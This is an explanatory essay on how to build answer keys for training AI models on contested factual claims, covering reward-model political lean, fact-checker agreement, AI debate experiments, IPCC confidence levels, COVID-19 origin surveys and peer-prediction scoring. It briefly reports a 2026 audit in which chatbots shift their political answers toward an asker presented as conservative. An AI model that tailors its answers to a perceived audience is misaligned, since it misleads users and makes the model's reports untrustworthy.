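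These results make inheritance from pretraining a good candidate explanation for the lean that Fulay and colleagues found. Their generated set had only 4,000 statements, probably too few to override much of what Pythia had already learned. Christian and colleagues identify pretraining as the source of bias in reward models, but they measured one-word preferences between values like love and freedom, and they didn't test Pythia, factual claims or left–right lean. Training Pythia reward models on randomly shuffled labels would be a useful test, because if those also leaned left, the facts could not be the cause.

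A preference that the reward model inherits from the language model also enters the formula for the trained model twice. Suppose annotators are evenly split over two answers, so the reward model should score them equally. If the language model starts at 60–40 in favour of one answer, and a reward model built from it keeps that preference, training with β = 1 produces odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a 69% probability for that answer.

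### The lean in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the training on plain facts with base models from 2025 or 2026, but other tests of newer chatbots find a left lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports results for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 political statements. Average scores ranged from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale where −2 is furthest left.

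The same models changed their answers when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican. Shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left, and the models that had started further left moved further. The study's interpretation is that models adapt to their audience, though a model that starts on the left also has more room to move right. Either way, a single score for a model's politics depends partly on how the tester introduced themselves.

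The link with size also has some support. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave language models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that compares voters' views with party positions. The models sided more with left-leaning parties, and the larger models did so most clearly. Their answers also changed with the language of the questions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many such studies and finds that they mostly agree on a left lean, although some report right-leaning answers on particular topics.

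Elle used Pew surveys of American opinion to compare the answers that seven reward models scored highly with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and groups with more extreme politics less well. Two of the seven, from OpenAssistant and UltraRM, were also among the three existing reward models that leaned left in tests by Fulay and colleagues. A reward model can therefore prefer left-leaning statements in pairs that GPT-3.5 wrote and still resemble a fairly conservative part of the country on survey questions. A developer who wanted to correct a model's political lean would first have to choose which test to measure it with.

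### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers seem to be a better source of labels than anonymous annotators, and they have checked many politically disputed claims. If their verdicts depended heavily on who did the checking, different organizations would reach different verdicts on the same claim.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Fact Checker column in *The Washington Post*. The following counts come from an archived Wikipedia article, *Fact checking*. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks and the *Post* 325, but only 77 statements appeared in both. The two gave the same rating to 49 of these and a close one to 22 more. Lim found fairly good agreement on outright true and false claims, which means much of the disagreement was over the ratings in between.

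Lee, Xiong and colleagues compared verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact on a larger scale in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. Of 749 matching claims, 228 had conflicting ratings at first (appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, 2023). After they adjusted for minor differences between the rating scales, only one conflict remained.

This may reassure a developer who needs hard labels, since "mostly false" and "false" both become "false". It is less reassuring for calibration, because the finer ratings are the closest thing in a fact-check to a degree of belief, and the two organizations conflicted on these in 30% of cases. Rating scales also measure several things at once. PolitiFact rates a claim "half true" if it is partly accurate but leaves out important details, which doesn't mean that the claim has a 50% chance of being true.

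Agreement between organizations is also measured only on claims that more than one of them checked, which makes it look better than it would be on contested questions. *Lost in translation* (2023) estimates that only 11.7% of fact-checks worldwide cover a claim that someone had already checked. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a set of 880 sentences from US presidential debates, only one of which was chosen for checking by all nine sources. It also notes that Full Fact, a British organization, checks claims for which reference sources exist. Fact-checkers tend to leave out claims without a settled answer, as tests like SimpleQA do, so any disagreement about those claims goes unmeasured.

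Fact-checkers differ more when they take on broad disputes. Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three American fact-checkers and found that they agreed climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

Agreement is also modest when several people label the same items independently. Researchers report it as kappa or alpha, two similar statistics where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020), two annotators judging real political claims reached a kappa of 0.64. Kappa was 0.68 for FEVER, one of the supposedly objective datasets that Fulay and colleagues used. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that report the news, found an alpha of only 0.39 among expert evaluators verifying claims, and its most senior experts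 had to decide the final labels.

Fact-checkers whose verdicts agree can still share a bias. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) scores how six organizations in the United States and India portray politicians, on a scale from −1 to 1. All three American organizations were highly critical of Donald Trump, with scores of −0.48 for PolitiFact, −0.61 for Snopes and −0.48 for Check Your Fact. The scores don't show whether he made more false claims or attracted more scrutiny. Left-wing journalists are probably not the whole explanation, because Check Your Fact belongs to *The Daily Caller*, a conservative outlet.

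The supply of professional verdicts is also shrinking. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June, after more than 30 had closed in 2025 and only 10 had opened. *The Washington Post* has dropped the column that Lim studied.

### Annotators' politics and balanced crowds

Suppose 90% of annotators who support one party mark a claim "true", and 20% of those who support the other do. A crowd with equal numbers from each side would mark it "true" 55% of the time. If four in five annotators came from the first party, the rate would be 76%, and if four in five came from the second, it would be 34%. A model trained to match the crowd's rate would give the claim a different probability in each case, and the developer might never have asked the annotators how they vote.

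Some evidence supports the obvious remedy of balancing the crowd. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, reports that a 2021 study in *Science Advances* by Allen and colleagues found that small, politically balanced groups of laypeople could do as well as professional fact-checkers. That standard wasn't very demanding, since the three professionals were unanimous on only 49.3% of the 207 articles they rated, with a kappa of 0.38. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared volunteers who write notes on misleading tweets with users who reply to tweets with links to professional fact-checks. On tweets that both groups covered, their majority verdicts agreed 80.2% of the time, and agreement was much higher on tweets they considered misleading than on the others.

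These comparisons use professional verdicts as the key, so they show that crowds can replace fact-checkers at lower cost, but not that either group is right about claims fact-checkers leave alone. Balance also needs a definition, because equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would give a different crowd from one drawn from the whole electorate, and neither matches the range of opinion in Germany or India. On the claim above, the balanced crowd's 55% is the average of two partisan rates, and it would stay at 55% however strong or weak the evidence was, unless the evidence changed some annotators' minds.

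There is little direct evidence on how a labeller's politics changes truth labels. The closest comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Before receiving any help, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptical ones 59% to 62%. General beliefs about the pandemic therefore made little difference to accuracy on specific claims. The two groups may still have made mistakes on different claims, which could be identified only by using the expert labels.

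### Letting two AI systems argue

Rahman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI systems could help such judges. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one verdict, which was correct half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

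| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. A single adviser often did harm. About half the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds when an adviser argued for the wrong one. The experiment overstates this danger for ordinary use, since a real adviser would be wrong less than half the time. But the danger still matters for developers who let annotators consult an AI system while they label.

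Answering 50% every time would earn a Brier score of 0.25. The judges' confidence scored only slightly better than that after a debate, and worse than that after a session with one adviser. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, most of all when they were more than 80% sure.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people and debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve with a single adviser. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting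 people discuss the question after the debate brought no further improvement. People's confidence was informative but too high, as only 75% of those at least 85% sure of their answer were right.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Some smaller open models got clearly worse. Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic. In their study, models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after a debate, compared with 69.8% for models without a persona.

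Both experiments had an answer key. Experts had labelled the COVID-19 claims from published research, and Carro and colleagues wrote one true and one false statement for each debate. The experiments therefore test whether judges can recover an answer that someone already knows. In a debate over a contested claim, the more persuasive side may be wrong, and there is no label to show this. The results support debate as a way to make annotators less dependent on one adviser, but the credence a judge reports afterwards still needs some other check.

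### When a model does the labelling

AI graders save much of the time and effort that human judgment takes. Human judges in Rahman and colleagues' study spent about 11 minutes on each claim. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. An AI grader also applies an instruction in much the same way to every claim, so its labels vary less than those of a hundred people who each read the instruction differently.

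That uniformity removes disagreement from the key and repeats the grader's mistakes. The annotators whose credences ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 split three to one at a threshold of 0.5, but an AI grader with their average credence and the same threshold marks the claim "true" every time. If seven people are each independently wrong on 30% of claims, their majority verdict is wrong on about 13%, whereas the majority verdict of seven copies of a model that are all wrong on the same 30% is still wrong on 30%.

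Carro and colleagues found that raising the number of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their votes. In panels of copies, judges that held the right answer against the majority switched to the wrong one more often than judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The accuracy of a panel of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, whereas seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Different developers' models may still share a political lean, as the tests of six recent models suggest, so a mixed panel doesn't guarantee independence on political questions.

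AI graders also apply their own standard of proof. The grader in *NewsBench* was reliable when it confirmed claims, but it rejected many that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% the grader was right or had identified a real ambiguity. In one case, a news report claimed that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Experts who accepted the claim presumably thought it was close enough. Training on the grader's labels would lower a model's probability for every loosely worded claim like this, even though no single label would look like a mistake.

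A developer can also give a grader an explicit target. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an AI judge rates the slant of an answer from 1 to 5. A balanced answer, rated 3, earns 4 points of reward, an answer rated 2 or 4 earns 2, and an answer rated 1 or 5 earns 1. This makes sense for questions of opinion, which a model shouldn't try to settle for the user. But on a contested factual question where the evidence clearly favoured one side, an answer that reported the evidence accurately could lose half the points or more under the same reward if the judge read it as slanted.

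## Expert opinion as the answer key

Most annotators know a contested question only from the news or a quick search, so a developer could turn instead to the people who produce and assess the evidence. A scientific panel may attach a level of confidence to each finding, a government agency may publish an assessment, and a researcher may survey specialists and average their probabilities. Only the survey produces a probability directly. For the other two, the developer has to convert words or votes into one.

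### How climate scientists state their confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, publishes reports assessing climate research. The scientists who write each chapter mark many findings with one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) reproduces the guidelines for choosing a level. Chapter authors weigh the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far scientists agree about it. For example, they have medium confidence that the global temperature last stayed at least 2.5°C above its 1850–1900 level more than 3 million years ago.

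Probabilities have a separate vocabulary, in which "likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, and "virtually certain" 99–100%. Chapter authors can use both scales at once. The 2021 report gives a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C for the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one.

The IPCC's confidence levels no longer have probabilities attached. Its 2007 report defined high confidence as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and low confidence as about 2 in 10, but new guidelines dropped these numbers in 2010. A developer who brought them back would give every low-confidence finding a soft label of 0.2, and a model trained on those labels would learn that such findings are probably false. But chapter authors may have low confidence in a finding simply because only two small studies have tested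 it, and if both support it, they don't make it unlikely.

### Scoring models against the IPCC

Lacombe and colleagues avoided the conversion by asking models for the confidence level itself. They collected 8,094 sentences that ended with a confidence level in brackets, taken from the three main volumes of the IPCC's latest assessment, and set aside 300 for testing. In June 2023, they showed the test sentences without the levels to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL. Each model had to name the level that climate scientists had chosen or answer "I don't know". No model answered "I don't know" more than 4% of the time.

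GPT-4 did best, giving the right level for 47.0% of the sentences when the prompt included four solved examples and 44.3% when it didn't. Three college-educated volunteers with no scientific training scored 36.2%. Always answering "high" would have scored 33.3%, since a third of the test sentences had that level.

To find the direction of the errors, Lacombe and colleagues converted the levels to a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and averaged the answers.

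| IPCC's level | Value | GPT-4's average (with examples) | Volunteers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

On average, GPT-4 rated low-confidence findings as medium confidence, and it recognized only 5 of the 50. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that all three models are overconfident about low- and medium-confidence findings. But GPT-4 underrated the very-high-confidence findings by just as much, and anyone who can barely tell the levels apart, and so stays near the middle, will make both errors. GPT-4's average over all 300 sentences was 1.60, close to the correct 1.50, so it had little overall bias. Command-XL's average was 2.18, so it was overconfident overall.

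GPT-4 may have done well partly because it remembered some of the text. Only the first of the three volumes came out before GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended. GPT-3.5 Turbo separated the levels about twice as well in that volume as in the others, and GPT-4 also did better on it. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that the models were recalling the text, though the volumes also cover different subjects, which might explain the difference.

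All three models are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly useful as history. A much higher score from a current model would show that the model knows what the IPCC concluded, but not whether the IPCC's confidence was justified. The answer key also covers only claims that chapter authors thought worth making, and the final reports contain almost no very-low-confidence findings.

### One survey on the origin of COVID-19

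Developers can follow a single panel, the IPCC, on climate change, but no body has the same standing on the origin of COVID-19. The two main hypotheses are natural zoonosis, meaning the virus passed from an animal to a person outside any laboratory, and a research-related accident. According to the March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *COVID-19 lab leak theory*, most scientists consider zoonosis more likely, but nobody has definitively ruled out a laboratory escape. Ebright (2024), a molecular biologist who disagrees with the majority, told a US Senate committee that laboratories in Wuhan, where the outbreak began, held the world's largest collection of bat viruses related to SARS.

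For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues asked 1,138 specialists, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, for probabilities about how the pandemic began, and got usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. The average probability was 77% for a natural origin and 21% for a research-related accident. A chart of the individual answers lets readers work out what a developer would get by using the survey in other ways.

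| How the developer uses the survey | Label for "COVID-19 had a natural origin" |
|---|---|
| Average of all experts | 77% |
| Median expert | 90% |
| Average of virologists | 82% |
| Average of epidemiologists | 72% |
| Share of experts above 50% | 81% |
| Share of experts above 95% | 25% |
| Majority vote, if "true" requires more than 50% | 100% |
| Majority vote, if "true" requires more than 95% | 0% |

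A model trained with the Brier score on every expert's own probability would learn to give the average, 77%. The median is higher because a few experts gave very low probabilities, which lower the average but barely affect the median. The last four rows show how much acceptance thresholds can matter with real experts.

### Who got into the survey

Ackerman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between virologists and epidemiologists. A developer who put only one group in the key would still move the label by about five points, up with the virologists or down with the epidemiologists. A developer could choose virologists because they know more about how viruses evolve, or epidemiologists, who study how diseases spread, because they more often thought that major gaps remained in the research on the origin.

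Virologists also have more at stake. When asked what should change to prevent the first human infection, experts mentioned oversight and regulation 63 times if the cause turned out to be a research accident, compared with 20 times if it was natural. New rules would apply to the laboratories where some of the respondents work. A commenter on *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that respondents may not have trusted the promise of anonymity, or may have wanted a published result that protected their funding. Ackerman and colleagues set up the survey so that even they couldn't link answers to names, but this wouldn't remove the funding motive.

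To protect participants, Ackerman and colleagues left out scientists in countries that Freedom House rates "not free". Medical Brief counts 60 such countries and territories, including China. The survey therefore has no answers from scientists in the country where the outbreak began. Those scientists could have seen evidence that others haven't, but they might also have been afraid to report an honest probability.

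Only 15% of the invited experts gave usable answers. In *Specialist Opinion*, written for a group that campaigns against risky virus research, Wain-Hobson accepts this rate as normal for such polls. If the 970 others would have averaged ten points lower than those who answered, the average of everyone invited would be about 68%, but nobody knows how they would have answered. People with strong views may be more likely to respond, and there are strong views on both sides of this question.

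### Counting agencies instead of people

The US intelligence agencies also investigated. In a 2021 statement quoted by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that two of its organizations leaned towards a natural origin and one towards a laboratory accident, "each with low or moderate confidence". Most of the others thought they had too little information to lean either way.

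The count later changed. By June 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned towards a natural origin, the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin, and the CIA and one other agency were undecided. In January 2025, the CIA also leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. The table turns each count into a label in two ways, once ignoring undecided organizations and once counting each of them as 50%. The 2021 labels rest on the assumption that all 18 members of the intelligence community count.

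| Date | Natural | Laboratory | Undecided | Label, ignoring undecided | Label, undecided as 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 67% | 53% |
| June 2023 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 71% | 67% |
| January 2025 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 63% | 61% |

These percentages are shares of agencies, not any agency's credence, so an agency that leans 55% towards one side counts as much as one that is 95% sure. Agencies also use "confidence" roughly as the IPCC does, to describe the quality of the information behind a judgment, so a developer can't read "low confidence" as a probability near 50%. Giving the FBI's moderate-confidence judgment twice the weight of a low-confidence one would cut the January 2025 figure from 63% to 56%, but nothing in the assessments supports that choice of weight.

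Counting institutions also gives each the same weight, however many scientists it employs. The label fell by eight points when the CIA alone changed its position. In the survey of 168 people, one expert switching from certainty on one side to certainty on the other would move the average by 0.6 points. The agencies can read secret reports that virologists can't, which is a reason to include them. But several may be reading the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

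### Forecasters and debate judges

A developer may prefer people with a record of accurate probabilities to people who know about viruses. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, superforecasters qualified by ranking among the most accurate 1–2% in US government-funded forecasting tournaments held from 2011 to 2015, or later by ranking near the top of a public forecasting site. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), more than 50 superforecasters discussed online, starting in December 2023, how the pandemic began and gave a natural origin a 74% chance.

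The superforecasters' estimate is close to the specialists' 77%, which may reassure a developer who worries that virologists are protecting their field. But the superforecasters had to rely largely on research by the same specialists, and they had talked to one another, so their answers aren't 50 independent checks. They earned their reputations on questions that resolved, and their skill may not carry over fully to one that hasn't.

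Judges in a formal debate can also supply a verdict. *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020), by Rootclaim, a project that calculates probabilities for disputed questions, gives an 89% probability that researchers had modified the virus to study it and released it by accident. Rootclaim's founder, Saar Wilf, later debated Peter Miller, who argued for zoonosis, meaning that the virus spread naturally from animals to people. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two sides together chose the judges, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The judges, who were paid $5,000 each, both decided for zoonosis in early 2024. A developer who used their verdicts as hard labels would train a model towards a 100% probability of zoonosis, whereas using Rootclaim's figure would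 train it towards 11% or less.

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complains that the judges couldn't tell which side's numbers were right and ended up with some average of the two. He argues that this favoured Miller, because Rootclaim had deliberately avoided extreme numbers and Miller had not. Wilf lost the debate, and his account of the judges' reasoning may be unfair to them, but the problem he describes is real.

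A developer who pools experts' probabilities into an answer key has to choose how to combine them. If the key uses the geometric mean of the odds, a common method, one expert who reports near-certainty can dominate it. A judge weighing two sides of a debate has to make the same choice. Suppose one side claims that the evidence favours zoonosis by a million to one, and the other that it favours a laboratory origin by ten to one. The geometric mean of the odds is √(1,000,000 ÷ 10), or about 316 to 1 for zoonosis, which is a probability of 99.7%. If the first side had claimed only a hundred to one, the result would be about 3 to 1, or 76%. Averaging the two probabilities instead would give about 55% in the first case and 54% in the second.

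### When 73 teams analysed the same data

Panels and surveys depend on specialists not letting what they would like to be true affect how they read evidence. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tested this on a politically charged question in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked each team to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. The answers ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one. Breznau and colleagues tracked each team's decisions, expecting these to explain the spread, but the decisions explained very little of it.

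Part of the spread comes from the ambiguity of the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social programmes, covering areas from pensions to housing. Teams that chose different pairs were testing different hypotheses. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to imitate the usual situation of researchers, who have a hypothesis and some data that seem to suit it, rather than find the best test. An answer key can have the same ambiguity. Experts who interpret a claim such as "immigration reduces support for the welfare state" differently can give it different labels, even if they agree about every more precise version.

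### Did the researchers' politics matter?

Before the teams saw the data, Breznau and colleagues asked every researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses those answers to sort 71 of the teams into three groups and compares their 1,253 estimates. A positive estimate means immigration increases support for social programmes.

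| | Pro-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Average estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Difference from moderates after adjustment | +0.027 | – | −0.057 |
| Average rating of the method by other teams | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The raw averages for pro- and anti-immigration teams are close, but adjusting for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines widened the gap to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). That is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

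Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five technical choices, such as whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number arriving each year. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. Researchers who rated the methods without seeing the results gave lower marks to both groups than to the moderates. This doesn't require dishonesty, since a team may stop looking once the data seem to confirm what it expected.

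This conclusion is in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but attribute them to a coding error. The adjustment for discipline compares teams with the same disciplinary make-up, so a team that is alone in its category drops out of the estimate. Four teams dropped out this way, and Auspurg and Brüderl say that those teams' 80 results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. With the four teams back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 81 reasonable alternatives to the original analysis and found no significant effect in any of them.

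Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error. They said their original paper had acknowledged its small sample, called the finding exploratory, and warned that nine anti-immigration teams were too few for a reliable estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The new rule in economics*, describes the data as noisy and criticizes Borjas and Breznau for marking results as significant at 10%, and then at 20% in their reply, when the usual limit is 5%. He adds that a weak result can still be some evidence about the direction of an effect if nobody selected it for being favourable.

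It is also unclear which answer the pro-immigration researchers wanted. A reader of the blog post notes that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state. If some pro-immigration researchers thought this way, the three groups don't accurately separate researchers by the result they hoped to find.

The experiment therefore gives weak evidence of a political effect but strong evidence that competent researchers with the same data can reach different answers. A label taken from a single team would depend heavily on which team it was, while an average over many teams is much steadier. Even if the adjusted differences in the table are right, weighting the groups equally would lower the average by only about 0.015, roughly a sixth of the gap between the two extremes. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the groups share, and academic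 panels on this subject will probably rarely be balanced, since only nine of the 71 teams here were anti-immigration.

### Why use experts, and when they can be checked

The argument for experts is that somebody has to read the evidence. The volunteers in the climate test could hardly distinguish low-confidence findings from medium-confidence ones, so a developer who asked them to label the IPCC's claims would have learned little. On many contested questions, the alternatives to specialists are annotators who know less or models that learned from what the specialists wrote. Asking experts for probabilities also avoids the acceptance thresholds that make verdicts hard to interpret. The survey average of 77% is open to many objections, but it is easier to defend than the 0% or 100% that a majority vote of the same people could produce.

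How far to trust such an average depends on whether anyone can compare the experts' judgments with outcomes, which is sometimes possible. The IPCC's guidelines include the finding that past projections of global temperature broadly match later observations. The chapter authors rate the evidence for this as limited and the agreement as high. A researcher could also check whether at least 90% of the claims the IPCC once called "very likely" have held up. The same check isn't possible for "high confidence", because the IPCC no longer attaches a number to that term.

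A developer could ask the experts in the COVID-19 survey questions in virology and epidemiology that will resolve within a year or two, then give more weight to the experts whose probabilities proved accurate. Risk analysts have long used a version of this method, with test questions whose answers they already know. The method would favour careful forecasters over people with strong opinions, but it would assume that whoever forecasts next winter's influenza well also judges the origin of a past outbreak well. The choice of whom to trust can matter far more on other questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%.

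New evidence could also settle the question itself. If investigators found the animal that carried the virus, or laboratory records that show an accident, anyone could score the 168 experts, though a single outcome would be little evidence of their calibration. Nobody can check the 73 teams' average for the effect of immigration on support for social programmes in this way, because nobody can observe how people in the same countries would have felt about pensions and housing without their immigrants.

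## Scoring answers against other people's answers

An expert who gives a careless or slanted probability for the origin of a pandemic faces no penalty, because no outcome will expose the mistake. Surveying more experts doesn't change that. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed payments that depend on how a person's answer relates to other people's answers, an approach they call peer prediction. Like a proper scoring rule, these payments are meant to make thinking hard and reporting one's real credence the best strategy, but they don't require a known outcome. A developer could use the answers as an answer key, or use the scores to train a model directly.

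### Paying people to agree

The simplest scheme rewards two people when their answers match. Lehmann, whose review covers more than 25 peer-prediction schemes, traces it to a computer game that Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players who can't communicate see the same picture and earn points if they type the same label, which gives AI researchers labelled pictures cheaply. But a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx will type "lynx", because a random partner probably won't know the species. Theorists have shown that this scheme can at best collect common knowledge, meaning what each player expects the other to know.

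The same problem affects probabilities. Suppose two specialists each start with a credence of 50% that a food additive is harmful. Each then reads a different study, which has a 70% chance of being right. A specialist whose study finds harm should now have a credence of 70%. But if her pay falls as the squared distance between her number and her colleague's grows, she should report the number she expects from him. The chance that his study also finds harm is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. An honest colleague would report 70% in that case and 30% otherwise, so she expects 53% on average and reports that.

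Her colleague can reason the same way and report 53% or 47%. Her best answer is then 50.5%, his moves closer to 50%, and they both end up reporting 50% whatever the studies found. The organizer, who paid them to read the evidence, learns only what they both believed before reading it.

### Scoring against the group average

Replacing the colleague with a large group seems like an improvement, because the average of many estimates is usually more accurate than a single one. Lehmann explains that this works if participants think the group's combined estimate is a better guide to the truth than their own belief, but an average can still fail to meet the conditions needed for honest answers.

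If the additive is harmful, 70% of the specialists' studies point to harm, and their honest forecasts average 58%. If it is harmless, they average 42%. The specialist with a credence of 70% therefore expects a group average of 0.7 × 58% + 0.3 × 42% = 53%, the same as she expected from one colleague. The average stays close to the initial 50% because each specialist has read only one study. If the group pooled all its studies before making a forecast, the result would be near 100% or near 0%, and she would expect 70% on average. She would then expect to score best by reporting her honest forecast.

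Researchers already use crowd forecasts as interim labels for questions that haven't resolved. *ForecastBench*, for example, scores open prediction-market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. If a model reports f and the crowd's forecast is c, the model's expected score is

(f − E[c])² + Var(c),

where E[c] is the crowd forecast that the model should expect and Var(c) measures how much it varies. The model can't affect the second term, so it does best by predicting the crowd. Suppose a crowd gives 30% to a group of events that happen 20% of the time. A model that says 30% gets the better interim score. Once the events resolve, its average Brier score is 0.17, while a model that said 20% gets 0.16. The interim label does little harm if an outcome later replaces it, but on a contested question it is the final label.

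Interim scores can help identify good forecasters early. Lehmann describes Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock's analysis of two past tournaments, which scored forecasters against outcomes where these existed and against the crowd's forecasts where they didn't. The crowd-based scores predicted later accuracy very well in one tournament and hardly at all in the other, and nobody has explained the difference. The advantage of adding them to outcome scores shrank as more questions resolved.

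### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a scheme that doesn't reward people for joining the majority. Each participant answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. An answer earns a reward if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In its usual form, the score for someone who gives answer k is

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ).

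Here xₖ is the share of participants who gave answer k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum runs over all possible answers, and pⱼ is the share this participant predicted for answer j. The sum is zero if the participant's predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 people judge whether the additive is harmful. Forty say "true" and predict that 50% of the group will say "true", while sixty say "false" and predict that 20% will say "true". The geometric mean of the predictions is 28.9% for "true" and 66.3% for "false".

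| | Said "true" (40 people) | Said "false" (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | ln(0.40 / 0.289) = +0.33 | ln(0.60 / 0.663) = −0.10 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.31 | −0.20 |

The minority scores higher because "true" was more common than the group expected. In theory, answering honestly raises your expected score because your own opinion is evidence about what others think. A specialist whose study points to harm expects 58% of the others' studies to point to harm, while one whose study points the other way expects 42%. Each therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

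Prelec and colleagues later used this idea to choose answers as well as pay for them. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted, so it would label the claim about the additive "true" even though 60% voted "false". In their tests it was right more often than a majority vote, but Lehmann reports that it did little better than simpler methods in several later tests.

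The serum is of limited use to a developer who wants calibrated probabilities because it works on a choice between fixed answers. Participants must turn their credences into verdicts, so the key again depends on how confident each person must be to accept an answer. The theory also assumes that participants start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Lehmann points to datasets in which people's starting beliefs were very different.

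Zhou and colleagues used Bayesian truth serum to reward experts for long-range energy forecasts, but some of the scores can't have reflected accuracy. Lehmann notes that for oil prices in Australia, predicted rises of 11% to 25% and of 51% or more earned high scores, while a predicted rise of 26% to 50% earned a negative one. Whatever the price turned out to be, the middle forecast couldn't have been less accurate than both of the others.

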